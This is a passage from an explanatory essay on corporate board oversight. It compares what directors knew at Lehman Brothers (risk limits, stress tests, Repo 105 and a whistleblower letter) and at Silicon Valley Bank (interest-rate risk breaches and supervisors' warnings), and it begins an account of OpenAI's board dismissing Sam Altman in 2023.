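The bankruptcy court appointed an outside lawyer, Anton Valukas, as examiner to find out why Lehman had failed and whether there were grounds to sue anyone. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010) draws on the company's emails and board papers, and on interviews with its executives, directors and auditors. It is fuller than the record on Boeing, much of which comes from one side's pleadings. Valukas calls a claim "colorable" when there is enough credible evidence for a judge or jury to uphold it, and he left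 it to them to decide whom to believe.

Lehman's board had a system for hearing about the company's main risk, whereas Boeing's board had none for safety. Lehman's Finance and Risk Committee generally met twice a year. The full board received reports on the company's risk-taking at every meeting, but those reports left out important information.

### Limits that moved

Lehman's main risk limit, which it called "risk appetite", was a ceiling on how much the company was willing to lose. Lehman Brothers' *SEC Risk Appetite, Risk Equity Review for CSE* (2005) defines it as the revenue the firm is "prepared to lose" in a year, measured at 95% confidence, meaning losses should exceed it in only about one year in twenty. Staff calculated every day how much of the limit the company was using. If the company exceeded the limit, a committee of top executives had to decide whether to reduce the risk,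 allow a temporary excess or raise the limit, and no law required them to reduce the risk.

In 2006 Lehman began to take more risk. It had mostly bought mortgages and loans to package and sell, but now it kept more assets on its own books, especially commercial property, stakes in private companies and leveraged loans, which are loans to companies already heavily in debt. These assets are hard to sell in a downturn. Management continued this strategy after the subprime mortgage crisis began because Lehman had gained ground on weakened competitors in earlier crises.

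Management raised the limit as Lehman took more risk. For the 2007 financial year, it increased the limit from $2.3 billion to $3.3 billion, although Madelyn Antoncic, the chief risk officer, had argued for $2.6 or $2.7 billion. A change in how management calculated the limit accounted for several hundred million dollars of the increase. Management raised the limit to $3.5 billion in September 2007 and to $4 billion by December. Lehman's average use still exceeded the limit every month from July 2007 to February 2008. The excess in January 2008 was $708 million, which puts average use at about $4.7 billion, twice the 2006 limit.

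Even these figures were incomplete for part of 2007. In May, Lehman committed to buying Archstone, an apartment company, including a $2.3 billion stake that it hoped to resell quickly. Lehman usually included a deal in its risk figures from the day it committed, but it left this one out for almost three months. If it had followed its usual practice, it would have been over the limit for much of the summer. Valukas found that the risk managers were struggling to calculate a stable figure for the stake, so the omission may not have been concealment.

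Other limits restricted the size of a single leveraged loan and the amount of risk in any one line of business. In late 2006 management stopped enforcing the single-loan limit because it was making Lehman lose deals. Antoncic objected, and so did Alex Kirk, who ran the credit business. Richard Fuld, the chief executive and chairman, and two other executives overruled them. Lehman eventually exceeded its limits by 70% on commercial property and 100% on leveraged loans.

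By July 2007 some executives saw the consequences. Ian Lowitt, who later became chief financial officer, wrote to Chris O'Meara, who then held the post, that "this is why one has concentration limits and overall portfolio limits". Ten days later, executives circulated a projection that Lehman would be $14.5 billion short of long-term funding in October, although its policy was to have a surplus of at least $2 billion.

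### What the stress tests left out

A stress test estimates how much a company would lose in a particular disaster. Lehman ran 13 or 14 scenarios each month, including a repeat of the 1987 stock market crash. The tests covered securities it traded, such as stocks and bonds, but left out commercial property and private equity. Until late 2007 they also left out, apparently by mistake, leveraged loans that Lehman had promised but not yet made.

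Leaving property and private equity out of the regular tests had been reasonable in 2005, when Lehman held little of either. Its regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), knew they were left out. By 2007 these holdings were central to the company's strategy. In 2008 the risk staff ran experimental tests that included them. One test put the maximum loss at $9.4 billion, of which $7.4 billion came from these holdings. Another showed a loss of $13.4 billion, of which they accounted for $10.9 billion. The regular tests would have shown only about a fifth of the loss in each case.

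The risk staff never shared these results with senior management. On this point the executives, too, knew less than the people below them.

### What reached the directors

In January 2007 management told the board about the higher limit and the plan to invest more of Lehman's own money. All the directors told Valukas that they had agreed with the strategy at the time. The board later learned that Lehman had exceeded its limit, but it did not receive the details it needed to judge how serious this was.

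| Subject | What management told directors | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm-wide risk limit | The increase for 2007, and later that Lehman had exceeded the limit | Some details of how large the excess was and how long it lasted |
| Concentration of risk | The plan to expand in riskier investments | Decisions to exceed some concentration limits and stop enforcing the single-loan limit |
| Stress tests | That they covered the "trading portfolio" | Until January 2008, that they excluded property and private equity |
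| Mortgages | That Lehman was tightening its subprime lending | That its loans in the next category up, called Alt-A, carried subprime risk too |

The description of the stress tests was accurate, but to understand it, a director had to know that "trading portfolio" did not cover Lehman's office buildings. On 29 January 2008 the committee's papers finally stated that the tests excluded property and private equity. None of the directors Valukas asked about the exclusion remembered noticing it or hearing an executive explain it, though he cites O'Meara's contrary recollection. Henry Kaufman, a former managing director of Salomon Brothers who chaired the committee, said the exclusion had not concerned him. Another director, John Macomber, said he would have wanted to know about it if it was material.

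Directors could not have learned from the January papers whether the omission was material, because staff did not run the experimental tests until later that year. A line stating that the usual tests missed four-fifths of the possible loss would have been much harder to overlook.

Better reports might not have changed what the board did. The directors generally said they would have liked more information about serious and lasting problems with the risk limits, but would not necessarily have acted on it. stories.finance's *Why Lehman Brothers Failed When It Did* blames management for disclosing too little about the risks and the board for not pressing for more.

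Valukas found no colorable claim against executives or directors over the risk limits and stress tests. In his view, the limits were mainly tools for management's own decisions, and the reports to the board were not incomplete enough to mislead it. The directors had received regular reports with no red flags, and Delaware law allowed them to rely on those reports. He also noted that Caremark claims typically concern a failure to monitor unlawful conduct, and Lehman's limits were not legally binding. He drew on the Delaware decision that dismissed similar claims over Citigroup's subprime losses. A board could therefore meet its Caremark duty without knowing how far the company had exceeded its own limits.

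### How Repo 105 worked

Lehman had bought assets it could not easily sell, and by late 2007 lenders and rating agencies wanted investment banks to reduce their debts. Lehman made its debts look smaller with a transaction it called Repo 105.

An ordinary repo, short for repurchase agreement, is a short-term loan. A bank hands over securities, receives cash, and agrees to buy the securities back a few days later for slightly more. The securities stay on its balance sheet and it records the cash as a debt. Repo 105 worked differently:

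1. Shortly before the end of a quarter, Lehman handed over securities worth at least $105 for every $100 of cash it received, a larger margin than usual. It agreed to buy them back, typically after seven to ten days.
2. Because of the larger margin, Lehman treated the loan as a sale under an American accounting rule. The securities left its balance sheet, and the debt of $100 did not appear there.
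3. Lehman used the cash to repay other debts, which reduced both its reported assets and its reported liabilities.
4. A few days into the next quarter it borrowed again, repaid the cash with interest and took the securities back.

The table follows a simplified balance sheet from Valukas, with $27 billion of shareholders' equity and a $50 billion transaction. It ignores interest and the extra 5% of securities.

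| Amounts in $ billion | Total assets | Reported liabilities | Actual liabilities | Assets divided by equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transaction | 800 | 773 | 773 | 29.6 |
| Ordinary repo, cash in hand | 850 | 823 | 823 | 31.5 |
| Ordinary repo, cash used to repay other debts | 800 | 773 | 773 | 29.6 |
| Repo 105, cash in hand | 800 | 773 | 823 | 29.6 |
| Repo 105, cash used to repay other debts | 750 | 723 | 773 | 27.8 |

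In the last row the bank owes exactly as much as it did at the start, but reports owing $50 billion less.

Lehman could not find an American law firm that would confirm these transactions were true sales. It relied on an opinion under English law from the London firm Linklaters, and its American businesses sent their securities to a London subsidiary to use that opinion. The transactions also cost more than ordinary repos. Martin Kelly, the global financial controller, told Valukas that their only purpose was to reduce the balance sheet. He said he had warned two successive chief financial officers, Erin Callan and Lowitt, that the transactions would damage Lehman's reputation if they became known.

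Valukas objected that Lehman had not disclosed what it was doing, but he did not decide whether it had broken the accounting rule. Investors and rating agencies watched Lehman's net leverage, a ratio of assets to equity that excludes items such as securities held as collateral.

| Quarter ended | Repo 105, $ billion | Reported net leverage | Net leverage without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2007 | 38.6 | 16.1 | 17.8 |
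| 29 February 2008 | 49.1 | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| 31 May 2008 | 50.4 | 12.1 | 13.9 |

In its papers, Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, usually treated a change of 0.1 in the net leverage ratio as material. Repo 105 lowered the ratio by 1.7 to 1.9. In early 2008, Lehman's use of Repo 105 was also about twice its own cap of $25 billion. Repo 105 made Lehman look less indebted at each date but had little effect on the trend. Reported net leverage fell by 4.0 over the six months, and would have fallen by 3.9 without Repo 105.

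The directors told Valukas that they had not known about Repo 105 and would have wanted to know. Regulators and rating agencies were also unaware of it. In the INSEAD study of board information, fuller risk reports were associated with better results, especially where directors could compare them with outside analysis. At Lehman, the comparison would have been useless because outside analysts relied on the same misleading accounts.

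Lehman's top executives knew about Repo 105, but the board had never heard of it. In March 2008 Bart McDade, a senior executive in charge of reducing the balance sheet, recommended that the Executive Committee cap the use of Repo 105. About a week later he described it in an email as "another drug we r on".

### Matthew Lee's letter

Matthew Lee was a senior vice president in Lehman's finance department and had worked there for 14 years. On 16 May 2008 he sent Kelly and other executives a letter alleging accounting improprieties. The recipients included Callan and O'Meara, by then the chief risk officer, according to International Business Times' *Lehman exec letter warned on misleading investors*. Lee wrote that the books contained tens of billions of dollars in unsubstantiated balances, and he criticised the accounting at the Mumbai office. He called the reporting of certain assets "potentially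 misleading to the public and various governmental agencies", in a sentence quoted by the accounting news site Going Concern.

In both Valukas's summary and the auditor's account, Lee raised Repo 105 with the auditor in an interview after he sent his letter. Accountancy Age's *Lehman's whistleblower booted out after red-flagging loans* instead describes the letter as being about Repo 105. If the letter had described the practice, directors could have learned of it by reading the letter.

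Lee had complained to some of the executives responsible for the accounts, but the board's audit committee, which by law had to have a procedure for accounting complaints, also learned of his letter. The committee explicitly instructed Ernst & Young to tell it about every allegation Lee made. Valukas bases his account of this on the committee's minutes and on interviews, about 18 months later, with four directors and with Beth Rudofker, who ran Lehman's internal audit.

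On 12 June Lee told Ernst & Young that Lehman had used $50 billion of Repo 105 transactions to move assets off its balance sheet at the end of the quarter. The auditor met the audit committee the next day and did not mention what Lee had said. According to Valukas, Ernst & Young then did almost nothing to investigate. Hillary Hansen, who worked on the audit, told him that she had not followed up on Repo 105 because the firm was still collecting information about Lee's allegations.

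Lehman filed its accounts for the quarter on 10 July, so the committee would have had almost four weeks before then to ask about the $50 billion. Lee had lost his job by the end of June.

The agenda for 22 July in Lehman Brothers' *Audit Committee Meeting* (2008) allotted ten of the meeting's 75 minutes to a review of Matthew Lee's letter. Rudofker was to present the review, and the directors would receive her report only at the meeting. The agenda does not show whether Repo 105 came up, but the directors' statements to Valukas imply that it did not.

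Ernst & Young may have failed to pass on Lee's warning because it had long known about the practice and did not take his remark as a new allegation. Accountancy Age's *Report claims E&Y knew about Repo transactions* recounts that William Schlich, the firm's lead partner on the audit, said it had known about Repo 105 for many years but had not approved it. *Lehman Whistleblower on Ernst & Young's Reaction to His Letter* (Newquist, 2010) reports that Lee later testified that the auditor knew about the transactions but apparently not how large they had become. The firm also had a reason to avoid the subject, since directors would have asked why it had not raised the matter itself.

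The committee handled the complaint as one would want a board to, by going outside management and asking for everything. But it sent the inquiry to the auditor, whose own work the complaint called into question. Wiggins, Bennett and Metrick (2014), in *The Lehman Brothers Bankruptcy D*, note that the auditor was already supposed to communicate certain issues to the committee, so the directors had two reasons to expect to hear from it.

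### The final week

The directors also learned very late that Lehman was running out of cash. The company kept a "liquidity pool" of cash and assets that it could supposedly sell quickly. On 10 September 2008 it told investors that the pool held about $41 billion. Two days later, less than $2 billion of it was easy to turn into cash. Lehman had pledged or deposited much of the rest with the banks that settled its trades, and could not take it back without endangering that business.

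According to Valukas, executives did not tell the board's finance committee about these commitments when it met on 9 September. The board heard about them at a meeting on the evening of 14 September. The minutes, quoted in the Risk.net article *Lehman board was kept in the dark about dwindling liquidity*, record Lowitt telling the directors that Lehman "had a liquidity problem". He later added that it had posted $17 billion in assets to JP Morgan. The directors voted for bankruptcy at the end of the meeting.

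Lowitt, who had become chief financial officer in June, told Valukas he had not been very attentive to what was in the pool. If so, the executive best placed to warn the board had not examined the pool closely enough to do so. Valukas found insufficient evidence that any officer or director had breached a duty in Lehman's public statements about the pool.

### Claims, denials and settlements

Valukas did find colorable claims over Repo 105 against Fuld, O'Meara, Callan and Lowitt for their part in the misleading accounts, and against Ernst & Young for professional malpractice. He found none against the non-executive directors. The claims against O'Meara and Callan included their failure to inform the board. Valukas had excused executives for leaving out details of the risk limits, partly because the board knew that Lehman was taking more risk, but the directors did not know that Repo 105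 existed.

Fuld told Congress in April 2010 that he had no recollection of hearing about Repo 105 while he was chief executive. McDade remembered discussing it with him in June 2008.

Ernst & Young stood by its last full audit, for the year to November 2007. Accountancy Age's *E&Y "negligent" in Lehman audits, report claims* reports the firm's statement that the accounts were fairly presented under American accounting rules. The firm said its lead partner had discussed the letter with the audit committee at least three times in June and July. It added that Lee had mentioned Repo 105 only briefly and had said he knew of no material errors in the accounts, and that the bankruptcy had cut its inquiry short. It also said Lehman's executives had never told it of any reservations about the transactions. This is a partial answer at best, because the auditor could have discussed the letter each time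 without mentioning what Lee had said about Repo 105.

Lehman's former directors and officers settled with investors for $90 million in 2011, and their insurers paid. Ernst & Young agreed to pay investors $99 million in 2013. In 2015 Ernst & Young paid $10 million to end a suit by New York's attorney general, with no finding of wrongdoing. The SEC never charged Lehman's executives. No trial determined what Fuld knew about Repo 105, or whether Ernst & Young should have told the audit committee what Lee had said.

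## Silicon Valley Bank, 2021 to 2023

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits from technology companies and the venture capital funds that invest in them. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and California's bank regulator closed the bank on the morning of 10 March.

Some directors of Silicon Valley Bank received notice that the bank was over its own limit for interest-rate risk, and government supervisors wrote to the whole board about its failings. By contrast, Boeing's board had no system for hearing about safety, and Lehman's board received regular reports that left things out. The Silicon Valley Bank case is therefore a good test of whether directors lacked information or failed to use it.

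Two main accounts describe what the directors knew. The Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, published a review in April 2023 that also covered its own mistakes. In August 2026 Judge Beth Labson Freeman issued a 206-page opinion after a trial over $1.71 billion that the bank's parent company had kept on deposit there. Legge's *Court Finds FDIC-R Entitled to Fully Offset SVB Financial Trust's $1.71B Deposit* summarises her findings, which rest on evidence that both sides could challenge.

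### What a rise in rates does to a bank

Suppose a bank has $10 million of its shareholders' money and $90 million of deposits, on which it pays no interest. It buys $100 million of seven-year bonds that pay 1.5% a year. Interest rates then rise to 4%. Investors can now get 4% on a new bond, so they will buy the old ones only at a discount. The bonds are worth their remaining payments, discounted at 4% a year (in $ million):

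1.5/1.04 + 1.5/1.04² + … + 1.5/1.04⁷ + 100/1.04⁷ = 85.0

The bank has lost $15 million, which is more than its shareholders put in. Whether it survives depends on the depositors.

| What depositors do | What happens to the bank |
|---|---|
| Stay, and accept no interest | It earns $1.5 million a year and gets its $100 million back after seven years |
| Stay, but demand 4% | It earns $1.5 million a year and pays $3.6 million |
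| Leave | It sells the bonds for $85 million and cannot repay the last $5 million of deposits |

If everyone withdraws, only the first depositors get all their money back, so anyone who suspects trouble has a reason to hurry. Deposit insurance removes that reason, but in the United States it generally covers only $250,000 per depositor at each bank. About 94% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022, according to *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's review.

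The bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term bonds, mostly mortgage-backed. The bonds carried little risk of default, but by the end of 2022 they had lost more than $15 billion in value. MUFG's *A closer look at Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) compares this loss with the bank's $11.8 billion of tangible common equity, roughly the shareholders' money available to absorb losses. The bank had classified these bonds as "held to maturity", so accounting rules let it keep them on its balance sheet at cost and disclose the loss separately.

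### The changed deposit assumptions

Banks commonly measure interest-rate risk in two ways. One estimates how a change in rates would affect net interest income, the interest a bank earns minus the interest it pays, usually over the next year. The other, economic value of equity (EVE), is the present value of everything the bank owns minus that of everything it owes. Silicon Valley Bank had many floating-rate loans and paid little on its deposits, so its managers expected higher rates to raise its income. EVE also counted the value that higher rates would take from bonds that would not mature for years.

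To calculate EVE, a bank has to assume how long its deposits will stay. A deposit that pays no interest and stays for years becomes more valuable to the bank when rates rise, because replacing it would cost more. That gain offsets some of the loss on the bonds. For the bank in the example, the result depends heavily on the assumption:

| Assumed time before deposits leave | EVE at 1.5%, $ million | EVE at 4%, $ million | Change |
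|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | −5.0 | −15.0 |
| Three years | 13.9 | 5.0 | −8.9 |
| Seven years | 18.9 | 16.6 | −2.3 |

The bonds and the depositors are the same in every row, so a manager can report less risk just by assuming that depositors will leave their money in the bank longer.

In April 2022, when its economic value of equity (EVE) measure was over the limit, Silicon Valley Bank began assuming that deposits would stay longer, citing a consultant's study and its own analysis. Its measured risk fell, although it still held the same bonds. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* (SVBFG was the parent company) calls the new assumption unsubstantiated. Many of the deposits were recent, the bank had little historical data, and depositors tend to leave sooner when rates rise quickly. EVE soon breached the limit again. The review does not establish that anyone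 intended to mislead the board.

Silicon Valley Bank's calculation included the bonds, whereas risk staff at Lehman had left whole classes of assets out of the stress tests. A director at Silicon Valley Bank would therefore have had to question an assumption about depositors to see why the result had improved.

### What the directors saw

The board approved the bank's risk appetite statement, which listed the main limits on risk, though the review does not identify who drafted it. For interest rates, the statement included only the income measure, and only for a gradual fall of one percentage point over twelve months. It had no limit on EVE and no test of a rise in rates, the scenario that occurred.

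The bank had limits on economic value of equity (EVE) in a separate treasury policy, which the board had also approved. The bank had breached its long-term limits on and off since 2017, and an internal chart shows EVE over the limit for most of the period from September 2020 to October 2022. Management reported the breaches to the board's Risk Committee. The Federal Reserve found no evidence that the full board knew of them.

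This information went beyond the executives to a committee of directors, but apparently no further. SVB's *Board Risk Committee Charter* (2022) made the committee's chair responsible for regularly reporting significant matters to the full board. Freeman found that the finance, risk and compensation committees all knew of the continuous breaches and failed to "effectively challenge" management, which suggests that more directors knew than the review implies.

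The remaining directors could also have found EVE in the bank's public annual reports. Bloomberg Law reported that the bank had included the figure for a decade, then dropped it without explanation from its last report, two weeks before it failed. A director who read the earlier reports could have asked what the limit was and whether the bank was within it.

The directors had a much better excuse regarding the danger of depositors leaving. From July 2022 federal rules required the bank to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress, and it repeatedly failed its own tests. At the end of August it was about $18 billion short. In October management changed two assumptions in the tests, which reduced the amount the bank needed by about $13 billion. Management did not give the board a substantive account of that year's deposit outflows and the risks they posed for 2023 until the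 materials for a meeting on 8 and 9 November.

The *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review states that the full board "did not receive adequate information from management about risks" and did not hold management accountable. It also states that the board put short-term profits ahead of risk management, and that executives' pay through 2022 depended on earnings and share returns, with no measure of risk.

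### Eight months without a chief risk officer

A chief risk officer runs the function that measures and challenges the risks other managers take. In February 2022 Greg Becker, the chief executive, indicated that he intended to replace the bank's chief risk officer, Laura Izurieta. She left the post in April, and the bank did not fill it until December. In the meantime a committee of senior risk officers ran the function. Many of them were new, and in August supervisors noted that they were "still completing baseline assessments".

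During the months when Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer, it removed the last of the hedges that protected its income against rising rates and began to fail its liquidity tests. Federal rules required a company of its size to have a chief risk officer. Supervisors could have cited the bank for a violation but decided not to because it was looking for someone to fill the position.

The chief risk officer's post had been of little use to the board even when it was filled, so the vacancy alone does not explain the board's ignorance. Supervisors found that the Risk Committee had held no sessions with the chief risk officer without other executives present. The committee relied heavily on Becker to judge her performance. Freeman later found that Izurieta had "virtually abdicated" her role as head of risk management. Most of the bond purchases that Freeman criticised also took place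 in 2021, before the vacancy.

### Warnings from outside

The directors had other sources besides management, though these did not all point the same way.

| Date | Source | Message | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Supervisors | Management satisfactory, liquidity strong | The bank |
| November 2021 | Supervisors | Six findings on liquidity, including weak stress tests | The bank, and the board by May 2022 at the latest |
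| January 2022 | BlackRock's advisory arm | Risk controls well below those of similar banks | The bank, but it is unclear whether directors did |
| 31 May 2022 | Supervisors | Board oversight, risk management and internal audit all inadequate | The board |
| 17 August 2022 | Supervisors | Governance deficient, but liquidity sufficient | The bank |
| 15 November 2022 | Supervisors | Interest-rate models unreliable | The bank |

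The May 2022 letter from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2023) and California's regulator went directly to the directors, so no executive could have filtered it. Supervisors had already discussed it with the board on 23 May. The letter was mostly about the board itself. It said the board had not held senior managers accountable or sufficiently challenged the risk information those managers provided, and that it lacked members with experience of managing risk at a large bank. The directors had until 31 August to produce a plan, including arrangements for private sessions with the heads of risk and internal audit.

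The bank responded slowly. It hired risk officers with experience at large banks. On 29 August the directors received a summary of gaps in its risk management, two years after consultants had first looked for them. According to the review, the board often treated supervisors' findings as a compliance exercise. One director told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth.

In December, a month after management described the outflows to them, the directors approved a $294 million dividend from the bank to its parent. Freeman found that the dividend's main purpose was to fund the parent's share buyback. She voided the payment because it had left the bank with too little capital, but she did not consider the directors grossly negligent, since the dividend followed an earlier policy and stayed within the bank's limits.

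The three urgent findings in the May letter concerned the board, the risk programme and internal audit, and none mentioned the bonds or a rise in interest rates. A board could have complied fully with the letter and still not have known that the bank was in danger. Examiners had seen the EVE breaches in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but they raised concerns about interest-rate risk only as advice or in spoken comments. They put off a full examination of the subject until the third quarter of 2023. They issued their first formal finding on it four months before the bank failed.

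While the bank was growing fastest, its supervisors also relied partly on its own risk reports and on simple ratios that suited ordinary banks. A satisfactory rating therefore partly reflected management's own account, which made supervisors a less independent second source of information than directors might have assumed.

The bank also hired the Financial Markets Advisory Group of BlackRock, the asset manager, in October 2020 to analyse the risks in its bonds, and later asked it to examine the treasury department that managed them. After the bank failed, people with direct knowledge of BlackRock's report described it to the *Financial Times*. According to Today in the Markets' *Silicon Valley Bank was warned by BlackRock that risk controls were weak*, which reproduces the newspaper's account, BlackRock gave the bank a "gentleman's C" in January 2022 and placed it behind similar banks on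 all eleven factors it considered.

At the 2026 trial, SVB's former treasurer acknowledged that the bank had disregarded BlackRock's advice to hold fewer long-term mortgage securities (Law360, *Silicon Valley Bank Ignored BlackRock's Advice, Judge Hears*). Freeman concluded that the officers had repeatedly acted against their advisers' recommendations and had hired the advisers to lend "legitimacy" to their decisions. If directors heard only that BlackRock was advising the bank, they would have been reassured without learning of advice that should have worried them.

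### Information or response

The timing of the purchases helps settle which failure mattered more. At the trial, an expert for the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes over failed banks, estimated that the bank would not have bought $32.7 billion of long-term bonds in the first three quarters of 2021 if it had respected its EVE limits. He estimated that it would have avoided at least $4.52 billion of losses as a result. Nobody rebutted his estimate, and Freeman accepted it. She added about $636 million for bonds that the bank kept after removing their hedges in July 2022.

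On these figures, nearly nine-tenths of the loss came from purchases the bank had finished eight months before the May 2022 letter. BlackRock's report and the supervisors' findings on liquidity also came after those purchases. Of the warnings described here, only the EVE breaches came early enough for the bank to prevent most of the damage. The Risk Committee received those warnings, so its members had enough information to ask why the bank kept buying. The treasury policy required a plan to reduce the risk after a breach, but Freeman found that the officers never produced one.

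On interest rates, then, the directors who knew of the risk failed mainly in their response. Any directors who did not know were poorly informed by their colleagues on the board as well as by management. On liquidity, the whole board had too little information until November 2022. It then had four months to act, with rates already high and the bonds worth far less than the bank had paid for them.

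The committee has a reasonable defense. In 2021 rates were close to historic lows, supervisors rated the bank's management satisfactory, and a limit that a bank has breached for years without harm can start to look badly set. The officers testified that they had doubted the EVE model, an excuse Freeman called "unfounded" and a pretext. But even if the committee shared their doubts, it could have insisted on a better model before the bank bought another $32.7 billion of bonds.

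### Blaming the supervisors or the run

Some critics put more of the blame on the Federal Reserve. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* accepts that managers and supervisors both failed, but disputes the review's claim that looser regulation after 2018 was also a cause. It points instead to inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest rate increases. In Senate testimony, the economist Paul Kupiec (2023) called for closer oversight of the Federal Reserve and suggested a Senate-confirmed inspector general.

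The review accepts much of the criticism of supervisors, who spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement action and had not delivered it when the bank failed. The directors' best defence for 2021 is that supervisors had rated the bank favourably. That defence is weaker after May 2022, when the same supervisors told the board that its oversight was inadequate.

Others blame the speed of the run. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion on 9 March, and the bank expected to lose more than $100 billion the next day, together about 85% of its deposits. Washington Mutual, a large savings bank that failed in 2008, lost $19 billion over 16 days. No board could have repaired a balance sheet in the time Silicon Valley Bank had left. At the trial, the trust that succeeded the parent company argued that an "unprecedented" run had caused the losses, according to Law360's *FDIC Says Excessive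 Risk Dooms SVB's $1.7B Claim*. Freeman rejected this because the bonds had lost value before the run began. She also accepted the FDIC expert's view that the bank would have had to sell them even without a run.

### The former leaders' account and the lawsuits

The trust defended the decisions of the bank's former leaders as reasonable at the time and accused regulators of judging them in hindsight (Sanneh, 2026, *SVB, FDIC begin trial over $1.7 billion in deposits*). Daniel Beck, the former chief financial officer, testified that the bank had consistently received satisfactory ratings, acted to reduce its risks and taken expert advice (Law360, *Ex-SVB Exec Defends Bank's Risk Appetite In FDIC Trial*). A day earlier, he had acknowledged that the bank took sustained "excessive risks" under its own definition (Law360, *Ex-SVB Exec Concedes 'Excessive Risks' As FDIC Trial Opens*). The former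 treasurer said he had never seen anyone do something he believed endangered the bank.

These are mostly the officers' explanations. The non-executive directors were not parties to the trial, which did not decide whether they personally owe anything. Freeman ruled on 28 August 2026 that the FDIC could keep the whole $1.71 billion, because the parent company was responsible for its officers' breaches of duty towards the bank. She found that the directors had not exercised oversight of the officers, but had not authorised them to exceed the limits. The trust can appeal. When she ruled, another court was still considering whether the parent's bankruptcy had already extinguished the FDIC's claims.

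In a separate case, the FDIC sued the bank's former leaders in January 2025, alleging "egregious mismanagement" and negligence. On 23 October 2025 Judge Noël Wise refused to dismiss the claims against Becker, Beck and more than a dozen other former executives and directors, as Bloomberg Law's *Ex-SVB Executives Must Face FDIC Lawsuit Over Bank's Failure* (2025) reports. She decided only that the FDIC had alleged enough to proceed. Her decision is the latest entry in Law360's list of its coverage of the case, *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation as Receiver for Silicon Valley Bank v. Becker*.

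A ruling in the other case suggests the FDIC will find it harder to win against the non-executive directors than against the officers. In February 2026 Freeman ruled that under California law officers are liable for ordinary negligence, while the business judgment rule still protects directors (Bloomberg Tax, *Ex-SVB Officers Lose FDIC Fight to Use Stronger Liability Shield*, 2026). If Wise takes the same view, the FDIC will probably have to prove that the directors' inaction over the EVE breaches was worse than ordinary negligence.

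## OpenAI and the dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Four days later, after nearly all the staff had threatened to quit, OpenAI decided to rehire him. Unlike Silicon Valley Bank's directors, who had failed to challenge their executives, OpenAI's directors removed their chief executive because they had stopped believing what he told them. However, they could not convince the staff that they had good reason.

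Most of the public evidence comes from people who took part. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, gave her reasons in an interview in May 2024. Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal* published a detailed account in March 2025, based on what insiders told her. A law firm investigated, but OpenAI released only a summary of the firm's findings. In 2026 several participants testified under oath in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor. However, the trial was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, not whether Altman had been honest with his board.

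### A non-profit board in charge of a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with a mission to build advanced AI safely and for the benefit of humanity. It later created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. In March 2024 the Daily Journal described OpenAI as a large, fast-growing business under a non-profit board still bound to the original mission. The directors had to make sure the business served that mission, even when investors might have preferred something else.

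David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk, told the jury that a non-profit's board oversees the officers and does not manage the organisation itself. He said that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of the board's most important responsibilities. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that he called it unacceptable for a chief executive not to give the board complete and reliable information. He was assuming facts that Musk's lawyers still had to prove.

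By November 2023 the board had shrunk from nine members to six. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and chair of the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent: Toner, who works on AI policy; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo. Sutskever testified in a deposition on 1 October 2025 that he had not often dealt with Toner or McCauley in 2023, and that he saw McCauley at the offices about as often as the board met.

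McCauley testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about the non-profit structure when she joined in 2018, because it could resist pressure from investors. But the structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. By 2023, she said, "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

Altman did tell the directors about some plans before acting on them. Willison (2026) reproduces an email from the trial exhibits, dated 1 October 2022, in which Altman told the board that OpenAI wanted to release a language model that people could run on their own computers. He said this would discourage competitors and promised to discuss it at the next meeting. The directors' complaint was that he left out or misstated other things they needed to know.

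### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two months after that email. Toner said on The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024) that nobody had told the board in advance and that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". Shivon Zilis, who was a director at the time, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis left the board before the dismissal, so she was not defending her own decision, but she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children.

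Altman appears to accept that he gave the board no specific notice of ChatGPT's release. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* quotes his reply that OpenAI thought of ChatGPT as a low-key research release, that the model it was based on had been available for about eight months, and that he had "talked a lot with our board about a release plan". The essay also quotes a report in *The Atlantic* that some employees had bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000.

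The essay concludes that the claim is true but would be misconduct only if Altman had broken a rule or expectation the board had set, and that no such rule has become public. This is fair, and it puts some of the blame on the directors, who could have asked for notice of every public release. Boeing's board had likewise never asked for a regular safety report. But Altman's reply doesn't fully answer Toner, because discussing a general release plan with directors is different from telling them a product is about to come out.

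### The Startup Fund

The OpenAI Startup Fund invested $175 million in young companies. Toner said that Altman had not told the board he owned the fund, although he "constantly was claiming" to be a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's account, reports that board members were surprised to learn that he owned the fund, because it meant that OpenAI's investors would not receive its profits.

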